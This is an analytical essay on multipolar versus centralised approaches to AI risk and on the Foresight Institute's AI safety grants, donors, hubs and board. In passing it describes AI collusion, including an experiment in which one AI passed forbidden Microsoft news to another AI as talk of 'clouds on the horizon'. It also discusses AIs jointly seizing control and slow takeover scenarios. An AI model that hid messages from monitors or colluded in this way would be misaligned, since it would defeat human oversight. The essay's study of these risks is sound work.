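| Up a thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

The side left with 10 percent loses most of what it had if resources grow by half, but becomes 200 times richer if they grow a thousandfold. Drexler said in the talk that the billionaires would build starships while the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft, and he insisted that he was serious.

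The extra value of taking everything is 0.69 in every row, because the whole is always twice a half. But growth increases what a side loses by attacking and failing. Suppose a side that attacks and loses ends up with half of what it owns today. Without growth, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 50 percent. If peace would bring a thousandfold expansion, the chance has to be above 92 percent. Drexler adds that real people would care less about the last doubling than the logarithm implies. Someone on $100,000 a year would work hard for $200,000, but someone who already expected $100 million might not risk much for $200 million.

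The argument depends on the two sides deciding once, looking ahead to the whole expansion. At the 3.5 percent annual growth Drexler gives as typical, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, and no government plans that far ahead. If the increase instead comes as ten doublings and the sides bargain afresh before each one, an even split of the next doubling is worth 0.69 and taking everything is worth 1.39. Taking everything is then worth twice as much as an even split at every step, compared with only a tenth more in the single decision. Drexler himself says that a series of small decisions isn't equivalent to one large one.

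It also needs trust, because the logarithm falls steeply as the amount a side holds nears zero, which gives fear more weight than greed. Suppose that whoever loses a war keeps a hundredth of what it has now, a change of −4.6, and that striking first works 80 percent of the time. Striking first is then worth 5.2 on average. Waiting is worth 6.9 if the peace holds and −4.6 if the other side strikes successfully. Waiting is better only if the chance of such a strike is below about 15 percent, so two sides that both want peace could still go to war out of distrust.

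A fair share of the wealth also protects nobody if the other side can turn its own share into an unbeatable weapon. Drexler answers that unequal powers can be secure if defence is strong enough, but the 2024 essay states this without arguing for it. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if gathering resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defenders have to gather enough to beat any weapon an attacker could build from whatever is still unclaimed, so they couldn't leave Mars alone and hope that everyone else did too.

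Some goals have no diminishing returns. A machine that counts paperclips values the last trillion as much as the first, and so does a person who wants to fill the galaxy with as many happy people as possible. For them, half of a thousandfold total is worth 500 and all of it is worth 1,000, so they would risk everything to get it all at any odds better than even, and growth would not make them more cautious. Drexler concedes that the wish for power over other people also remains a problem. His calculations give comfortable governments a good reason to make a deal, but they barely apply to the machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

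### The case for a single authority

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for strong central control in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn useful balls and some mixed ones, but the urn might hold a black ball, a technology that destroys any civilisation that finds it. He didn't claim to know that it does. He argued that if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, only very effective policing and global governance could prevent ruin.

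Attackers have the advantage, because if one person in ten million would use such a weapon, defenders have to stop every one of about 800 people. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of the book, accepts this danger, which it calls "small kills all", and gives engineered viruses as the nearest example.

But they think a world government would be a worse risk. It would also be made up of people, and its power would attract those who want power most. Even good rulers could be blackmailed or removed in a coup. Hanson had warned that if a single authority ran everything, it could destroy everyone by destroying itself. Trying to set up a world government might also start the war it was supposed to prevent, because nuclear powers that expected to lose their independence could attack first.

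Whether many independent powers are safer than a single government depends largely on whether one power's failure stays inside its borders. Suppose each of ten independent powers has a 10 percent chance of catastrophic failure, and a single government would have the same chance. If a failure ruins only the power responsible, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, far below the single government's 10 percent. If any failure ruins everyone, as an engineered plague might, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent, and the single government is safer. Tyranny mostly stays within borders and pandemics mostly spread, so Foresight and Bostrom each have the better argument about the disaster they worry about most.

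To guard against pandemics, *Gaming the Future* proposes an "active shield", a term Drexler used in 1986. Sensors would watch for dangerous work even in small laboratories. The data would stay encrypted unless it met criteria that everyone had agreed on, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reports explosives and nothing else about a suitcase. If it did, robots would stop the work. Different parties would run different parts of the shield, and if one part misbehaved, the others would shut it down.

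The US National Security Agency set a discouraging precedent. One of its officials, William Binney, built a system called ThinThread that kept people's data encrypted until a judge found good reason to read it, but the agency cancelled it and adopted a system without that protection.

The shield also comes closer to a singleton than the authors would like. In 2017 they wrote that it would hold "an effective monopoly of force". Bostrom's definition doesn't require a dictator, and a single set of rules that nobody on Earth can resist might qualify. They can reply that no single party would control the rules, but then they disagree with Bostrom about how to design a world authority, not whether to have one. They admit they greatly fear that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. They also write that they "have no simple answer" to the danger that one country might deploy it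 before the others.

A singleton might also arise without anyone choosing it. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the first AI to gain great power would use it to keep others from catching up. An attack could also come from an AI that isn't in the lead. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a 2025 analysis, considers a fast strike on existing weaknesses and a slow attack in which AI becomes part of everything before it acts. It finds that defenders have a lasting disadvantage because their AIs have to obey the law. Foresight's authors would answer that better security removes the weaknesses in advance, which is true if the security is in place before an attack.

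Bostrom had an older reason for taking singletons seriously. In 2004 he argued that unlimited competition might eventually favour beings that do nothing but work, with no play, love or even consciousness, and that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. *Iterate the Game*, the closing chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, takes up the idea. It predicts that most future activity will take place near subsistence, but argues that this need not involve suffering. If efficient work needs no thinking mind, nobody is there to suffer, and if it does need one, happy minds probably work as well as miserable ones. This answers the worry about suffering but not Bostrom's, since he would count a universe of busy machinery without consciousness as a disaster. The chapter also predicts that pockets of surplus, possibly far larger than our whole world, will survive for those who prefer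 them. That depends on the busy majority continuing to respect the pockets' boundaries.

### When AIs cooperate with each other

Madison's scheme works because politicians find it hard to conspire, but AIs might not. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, made this the main objection to the book. AIs may be able to read one another's code, exchange ideas without putting them into words, and agree on a contract in seconds. That could bear out Yudkowsky's warning that several AIs might make a deal that leaves humanity out and together act as a single ruler. The reviewer thought the truth lay somewhere between this and Foresight's hopes, and found the uncertainty scary.

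The review compares people's position to that of cats, who have trained humans to feed them, stroke them and pay their vets. People are fond of cats but still agree among themselves to neuter them, without the cats having any say. A balance of power among humans doesn't help animals that aren't part of it. The US Constitution provides a more uncomfortable example. For more than seventy years, its checks and balances worked between states and branches of government but didn't protect the millions of people whom the law kept in slavery, because those people weren't parties to the bargain.

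*Gaming the Future* acknowledges that AIs can collude. The online text describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and forbade it to pass the news on, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon. A second AI worked out what the clouds meant and changed its investment advice. The text also presents AIs that can verify each other's code as an opportunity, since they could keep promises that people can't. It argues that people should have such assistants too, so that they can take part in the same agreements. Beyond that, it expects that people will have to develop a solution over time.

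The reviewer looked to Drexler's defences against conspiracy for something more definite, and gave them a 50 percent chance of providing enough time to find a lasting answer. Their costs seemed modest to the reviewer, who thought ordinary software companies still wouldn't pay them unless they were already worried about collusion. The reviewer also rejected the book's claim that people must prevent a world takeover "at all costs", because a world run according to Vladimir Putin's goals would be terrible, but better than extinction.

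### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position in 2023 and named it d/acc, for defensive and decentralised acceleration. He wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. *d/acc* (2025), his report on the first year, divides these into biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and presents the idea as Ethereum's values applied to the wider world. Duettmann introduced the 2024 edition of *Gaming the Future* as exploring many of the same themes, and Foresight had a d/acc session at its 2025 Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico. The book came first, but Buterin may not have drawn on it, since he and Miller both worked on cryptocurrency, where such views were common.

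Much of what Buterin proposes is easier to accept than an active shield. Cleaner indoor air protects people from both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody has to inspect a laboratory or decide who is dangerous. But air filters don't stop missiles, and a world with only d/acc would still need some answer to weapons that defenders can't block.

Buterin has also gone further than the book toward central coordination, which is unusual for a decentralist. In the 2025 report he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, in case milder measures weren't enough. This would give more time for defence, but nearly every government and chipmaker would have to agree to it.

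### When people have nothing left to trade

Foresight's strategy depends on people staying useful to the machines, or at least owning something. The AI chapter appeals to comparative advantage, the principle behind Hall's argument that a self-improving AI would gain by trading. Comparative advantage implies that even people who are worse at everything have something to sell. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that they can earn a living. If an AI can paint a portrait for 5p worth of electricity, few customers will pay a painter much more than 5p for one just as good, unless they want a human to have painted it.

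In 2017 the same three authors had been blunter, writing that people would have little comparative advantage once AI fully surpassed them. They proposed giving everybody tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. Extraordinary growth would bring very high returns to anyone who owned capital. In a 2018 talk, Drexler put the power available in the solar system at 10²⁶ watts. Divided among eight billion people, that would give each person about 600 times as much as all of humanity uses now. The owners would be extremely rich for as long as somebody enforced their claims, but by then machines would do most of the enforcing.

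In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues turned this weakness into a general argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". They agreed that economies and states serve people fairly well today, but thought this was partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people could lose their influence without a coup. Each firm and ministry would find it cheaper to consult them less, and those that kept consulting them as much as before would fall behind. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument challenges the foundation of Foresight's case. If civilisation is a superintelligence that serves human interests because humans make up its parts, replacing those parts could change whom it serves, even if every replacement was voluntary.

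The same worry leads some writers back towards central institutions. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that even democracies could turn autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. It suggests a multinational project to develop AGI, or a larger role in chipmaking for democracies outside the United States. The chipmaking proposal is multipolar in Foresight's sense, but the multinational project would put the most powerful technology in one place and rely on the partners to watch each other.

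Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the point about governments by comparing them to oil states in their 2025 essay "The Intelligence Curse". A government that gets most of its revenue from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. One that gets it from oil has less reason, and many such governments have neglected their people. Revenue from data centres could have the same effect. *Gaming the Future* proposes spreading ownership widely, which would help if people kept their shares. But shareholders who add nothing to a company depend on the law to protect them, and citizens would need to keep control of the law after the state had stopped depending on their work.

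## Foresight's AI safety grants and hubs

Until 2023, Foresight influenced AI safety mainly by bringing people together and publishing their ideas. That August it began paying for research, starting with problems that *Gaming the Future* had left open, such as how to stop AIs from conspiring and how to secure the systems they run on.

### Three areas, then four

Allison Duettmann, then the Foresight Institute's chief executive, announced that she expected it to grant $1 million to $1.2 million a year in three areas that she thought might be under-explored. Two of them follow directly from the multipolar strategy. People who live among many AIs need software that the AIs can't break into, so Foresight offered money for computer security and cryptography. They also need to know when AIs will cooperate and when they will collude, so Foresight offered money for game theory and simulations with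 many agents.

The third area was neurotechnology, especially whole brain emulation, or uploading. In the launch newsletter, Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, the organisers hoped that faster work on emulation could change the order in which technologies arrive, so that software with human values might exist in time to reduce the danger from AI without them. They thought an emulation might have such values because it came from a human brain. They also wanted to try a cheaper "lo-fi" version, for example by training a model on video of a mouse's whole life without any brain data.

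Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2000, when he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. But the notes for Foresight's gathering that May were pessimistic about uploading, because AI looked much easier. AI has since advanced enormously and nobody has emulated a human brain, so emulation is now further behind. An emulation would also have a particular person's values, including the bad ones, and might think much faster than that person. The case for the lo-fi version is weaker still, because a model trained on video would learn what a mouse does without necessarily learning why.

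Foresight had funded ten projects with $440,000 when it asked for more money on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors. In the request, *Increasing the funding distributed by Foresight Institute's AI safety grants*, the organisers estimated that those ten projects could have made good use of $2.4 million. Foresight gave nothing to another twelve applicants it thought worth supporting, who had asked for at least $890,000 in total.

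Foresight later added a fourth area, the automation of research and forecasting, and raised its planned spending, as Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* records. The size it announced has moved around a good deal:

| When | Planned grants per year |
|---|---|
| Launch, August 2023 | $1–1.2 million |
| After adding the fourth area | $1.5–2 million |
| Call that closed in September 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million |
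| Mid-2026 | about $3 million |

The 2025 figure is the least certain because its source, *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, is a listing on an effective altruism website and carries a warning that AI generated the text.

The Foresight Institute (2026) reported in its audited accounts that its AI safety program cost $1,521,588 in 2024, about two-fifths of its total spending that year. This was near the bottom of the range it had announced with the fourth area.

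### Who pays

The program began with a recurring donation of about $1 million a year from a donor Foresight didn't name. A much larger gift followed in 2024. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a copy of the institute's tax return, lists a $4,486,088 contribution that was neither cash nor shares. The audited accounts show that it was cryptocurrency, which the donor had restricted to AI safety and an endowment. This gift made up nearly half of Foresight's revenue that year.

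At the end of 2024, Foresight held $1.42 million for AI safety and a $2.03 million endowment for whole brain emulation. Charities normally invest an endowment and spend a few percent of it each year. If Foresight spent 4 percent, the emulation endowment would pay for one grant of about $81,000 a year.

These sums have made a small organisation much larger. According to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, Foresight's revenue was $136,880 in 2010, the year it appeared at Thiel's fundraiser, $501,957 in 2020 and $9.36 million in 2024. Revenue had already tripled in 2021, before the grants began, but AI safety donors may have contributed to that rise too. In the second half of that year, Jaan Tallinn gave $485,000 through Foresight to another group, the AI Objectives Institute.

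Tallinn, who began giving to Yudkowsky's institute around 2010, has since become a regular donor to Foresight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to Tallinn and a few other donors, lists $80,000 from him in 2022, $51,000 in 2024, $175,000 in 2025 and $769,000 in 2026. He pledged another $293,000 in 2026 on condition that Foresight raised money elsewhere. The fund also lists $51,000 in 2026 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. All of this was general support, which Foresight can spend on grants, salaries or conferences as it likes.

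In July 2023, a month before the program launched, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, recommended $1 million for Foresight. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), the money was for Existential Hope, a project about good futures, so this donation was not the origin of the program. The Future of Life Institute says a further $290,000 in October went to that project and to Foresight's "tech trees".

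By 2026 Foresight also listed three companies as funders: Protocol Labs, which builds decentralised data storage, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Sonia Arrison, one of Foresight's directors, founded 100 Plus Capital.

Much of this money depends on how well the technology industry does. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash in AI companies would shrink donations for AI safety. A commenter on the draft thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

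### Hubs in San Francisco, Berlin and Cape Town

In 2026, for its fortieth anniversary, Foresight opened hubs called AI Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin. They offer grants, free office space and free use of computers that the institute controls. People can apply for a desk or computing time without a grant. Foresight holds workshops there and pays for grantees' travel to them.

The Foresight Institute's newsletter *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* attributed the launch to concern about computing power, talent and decisions about AI risk ending up in few hands. The organisers thought this could harm both innovation and safety, so they responded with a network of local hubs whose members would share what they learned.

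The first partner hub, or "xNode", is in Cape Town, where Foresight works with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight hopes other groups will start their own hubs and keep control of them. It offers suitable teams advice on computing and a little start-up money.

The hubs also resemble Foresight's earlier Senior Associates' weekends, which were for making contacts. The organisers of the hubs expect most of the value to come from what members do together between scheduled events. But Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work at a hub in person, which is in tension with its aim of spreading AI research more widely. A researcher in Manila would have to travel to one of the cities where AI companies already gather, or to Berlin. The Cape Town hub reduces this problem a little, and more partner hubs would reduce it further.

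### The October 2026 call

Foresight's latest call for proposals closed on 31 October 2026. Typical grants were $30,000 to $100,000, with more for exceptional projects. Foresight's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* requires grantees to publish their code, data and other results as open source, and applicants to show that they can achieve something concrete within one to three years. Applicants should also be "AI-first", spending on computing and automation instead of hiring a large team.

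The first of the call's three parts was local computing, using equipment that individuals or communities own and keep themselves. Foresight Institute's *I. Local Compute* described the ideal proposal as a business that would design a cheap cluster for ordinary people to set up and sell it in large numbers. The organisers noted that Christine Peterson had coined the term "open source software" in 1998. They accepted that open computing "can be dangerous in some ways" but thought centralisation had risks too.

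The second part was coordination and accountability. Foresight wanted projects on how large numbers of people and AIs can work together, how people can stay influential as AI takes over more work, and how to judge AI companies independently, for example through insurance. If an insurer thinks a company's AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, a fair annual premium is $1 million. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the premium falls to $100,000, so the company saves money by being careful. This works only for damage that an insurer can afford to cover, which excludes the disasters that worry Yudkowsky.

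The third part, "AI-first science", covered the benefits that Foresight hopes safe AI will bring. It included automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation, unusual biology such as replacing worn-out parts of the body, and biostasis, the preservation of bodies or tissue for later revival, of which cryonics is one form. Several guests at Foresight's gatherings in 2000 were interested in both nanotechnology and cryonics, and about 25 years later both are eligible for funding under the same call.

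### What the grantees have produced

Foresight's published list of grantees gives names and institutions but not results. It includes well-known people from outside the institute's old circle, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden. It also includes several people who work on the subjects of *Gaming the Future*, and their cases show how hard it is to tell what resulted from a grant.

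Gernot Heiser, of UNSW Sydney, leads work on the seL4 operating system core. His group completed its security proof in 2009, fourteen years before the grants began, so Foresight can't take credit for it, though a grant could have helped to extend it or make it easier to use. Mark Miller's best-known work is older still, running from the 1988 papers with Drexler to his 2006 thesis.

Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is a more promising case because CaMeL and his other 2025 paper on prompt injection both fit Foresight's security area, but Foresight's list doesn't connect his grant to either paper. The same problem arises with Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California.

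Lisa Thiergart's grant may have been better suited to a small funder. She is listed with the Security Level 5 Task Force, named after the top level of the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting AI models from theft. Level 5 is meant to stop even the most capable governments. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn and Moskovitz give the group a total of $439,000. Foresight's money may have helped the group to get started and attract these larger sums if it came first, but it probably mattered less if it came later.

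According to tax records, Foresight paid $1,468,345 in grants of all kinds in 2024, including $596,000 abroad. Its nine research grants to American organisations ranged from $50,000 to $145,419. FAR AI, a safety research group, received $107,110, the University of Pennsylvania received $100,000, and Convergence Analysis, which studies future scenarios, received $77,116.

Foresight must know more about its grants than its list shows, because grantees have to report on their progress and spending. In its Manifund appeal, it also planned to spend a fifth of whatever it raised on administration, including evaluating the grants. Donors would learn more from even a short account of which projects met their goals than from the names.

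### The Norm Hardy Prize

Along with the grants, Foresight announced a smaller award, the Norm Hardy Prize (*Foresight AI Safety Grant Computer Security Prize Launch*). The prize is worth $10,000 a year and is named after the programmer who described the confused deputy. Protocol Labs and Miller's company Agoric sponsored it. It rewards work on usable security, which means making the safe way to do something also the easy way.

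The prize addresses the inconvenience that leads owners to give AI agents more access than the agents need. The judges look for designs that help people understand what they are allowing, preferably without having to think about it. The prize is meant to encourage designs like Marc Stiegler's CapDesk.

A $10,000 prize won't pay for much research, but it can draw attention to work that other awards ignore. Usable security is a good subject for such a prize because a convincing design can be simple, and other programmers can copy it.

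### Small grants and large budgets

AI companies can easily outspend Foresight. Its planned grants for 2026 total $3 million, which a company with a budget of $10 billion a year spends in less than three hours. Other safety funders are also much larger. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a grant of $36 million, which would take Foresight twelve years to give away at the 2026 rate. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed eight days before Foresight's, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Foresight's grants were usually no more than $100,000.

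Some of Foresight's grantees would probably have done similar work without its grants. In 2024 Foresight gave $70,000 to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give MATS $639,000.

Foresight responds that it looks for neglected work and accepts that much of it will fail. This can make sense even with small sums. At $50,000 each, $3 million pays for 60 projects. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of starting something important, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. But the argument depends on those assumed odds, and if they are really 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to about 6 percent. Published results would help narrow down the true odds. The argument also works best for projects that larger funders have turned down or never heard of, which doesn't describe MATS.

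### When success adds risk

In its Manifund appeal, Foresight named two likely ways the program could fail. The projects might turn out worse than expected, or the chosen areas might not matter to AI safety. A project could also succeed and make the world more dangerous.

In its earlier calls, Foresight wanted AI that finds flaws in software, tests defences and writes mathematical proofs. A published proof that a program is secure mostly helps the program's users, but attackers can also use a published tool that finds flaws. If 1,000 organisations use a program and 950 of them repair a flaw within a week, an attacker with the same tool still has 50 targets. In mid-2026 Foresight preferred open source but allowed exceptions for specific reasons. The October terms require open source, which gives grantees less freedom to withhold a discovery that should not be published.

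Local computing has a similar drawback. A $100,000 cluster can't train a leading AI model, but it can run a capable one that someone else has released, and nobody outside can see what it is doing. That privacy appeals to dissidents and hospitals, but it also makes harmful use harder to spot and would weaken any emergency limit on computing of the kind Vitalik Buterin has discussed.

The nanotechnology grants raise again the worry that led Drexler and Peterson to found the institute, because AI that automates nanotechnology research would bring molecular manufacturing closer. Grants of $100,000 are unlikely to bring it much closer, but they may also be too small to make AI safer. Foresight therefore needs a reason to think that each dollar achieves more in safety work.

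There is a fairly good reason to favor software. One person can write a security tool that everyone else can copy for free, whereas building molecular machines requires laboratories and years of experiments. But the "AI-first" rule weakens this reason, because it aims to make science as cheap as software. If it works, it will remove some of the difference that makes the nanotechnology grants look harmless.

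### Two aims in one call

Foresight says the call is for work on two connected problems, making the arrival of capable AI go well and using AI to do valuable science. It has given the second problem more weight during 2026. In the middle of the year it gave larger grants to AI safety areas and smaller ones to longevity and nanotechnology. In the October call, the smaller grants were for human empowerment and for insurance and governance, while nanotechnology and biology were among the areas eligible for larger ones. The change may be partly because a laboratory project usually costs more than a paper on insurance.

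Foresight also changed how it judges proposals. In mid-2026 it exempted longevity and nanotechnology projects from its AI safety criteria, but the October criteria have no such exemption and include how much a project reduces existential risk from AI. Taken literally, they require a nanotechnologist to explain how a better molecular machine makes AI less dangerous. Some could do so honestly, but others will be tempted to make up a connection. It would be clearer to judge these projects separately from AI safety projects.

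Foresight must spend money restricted to AI safety on that work, and its audited accounts list the money separately, which gives some protection to donors who care about only one of the aims. General support, such as Tallinn's, has no such limit. He may not mind, since in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended that he give $166,000 to the MSEP Project, which makes software for designing molecular machines. Foresight hosted the software's launch with Drexler that October.

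### Foresight's leaders at the end of 2026

Duettmann, who joined in 2015 and started the grant program, stepped down as president and chief executive in October 2026, the month the call closed, and remains on the board (Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*). Peterson, one of the founders, has returned to run the institute as interim president at a time when much of its money is for AI. She was already listed as a past president in the tax return for 2013.

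The other directors are Arrison, Dean Tribble and James Bennett, who was on the first board. Tribble joined by 2022 and runs Agoric with Miller. He was one of the two reviewers who found the holes in the browser built on Miller's language E. Chip Morningstar, the board's secretary until 2023, was a founder of Electric Communities, where Miller and his colleagues first built E. Miller's school of computer security has thus been represented in Foresight's leadership as well as in its book.

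The same small circle therefore supplies directors, sponsors and grantees. Agoric sponsored the Norm Hardy Prize, Agoric's chief executive sits on Foresight's board, and Foresight lists Agoric's co-founder Miller among the people it has funded. Foresight reported on its 2024 tax return that it made no grants to related persons and that it requires directors to disclose their interests every year. Outside technical advisers also assess the stronger applications. These safeguards are reasonable, though publishing the results of the grants would add another. The review of the October applications should take about three months, so the first grants under Peterson are likely to come in early 2027.
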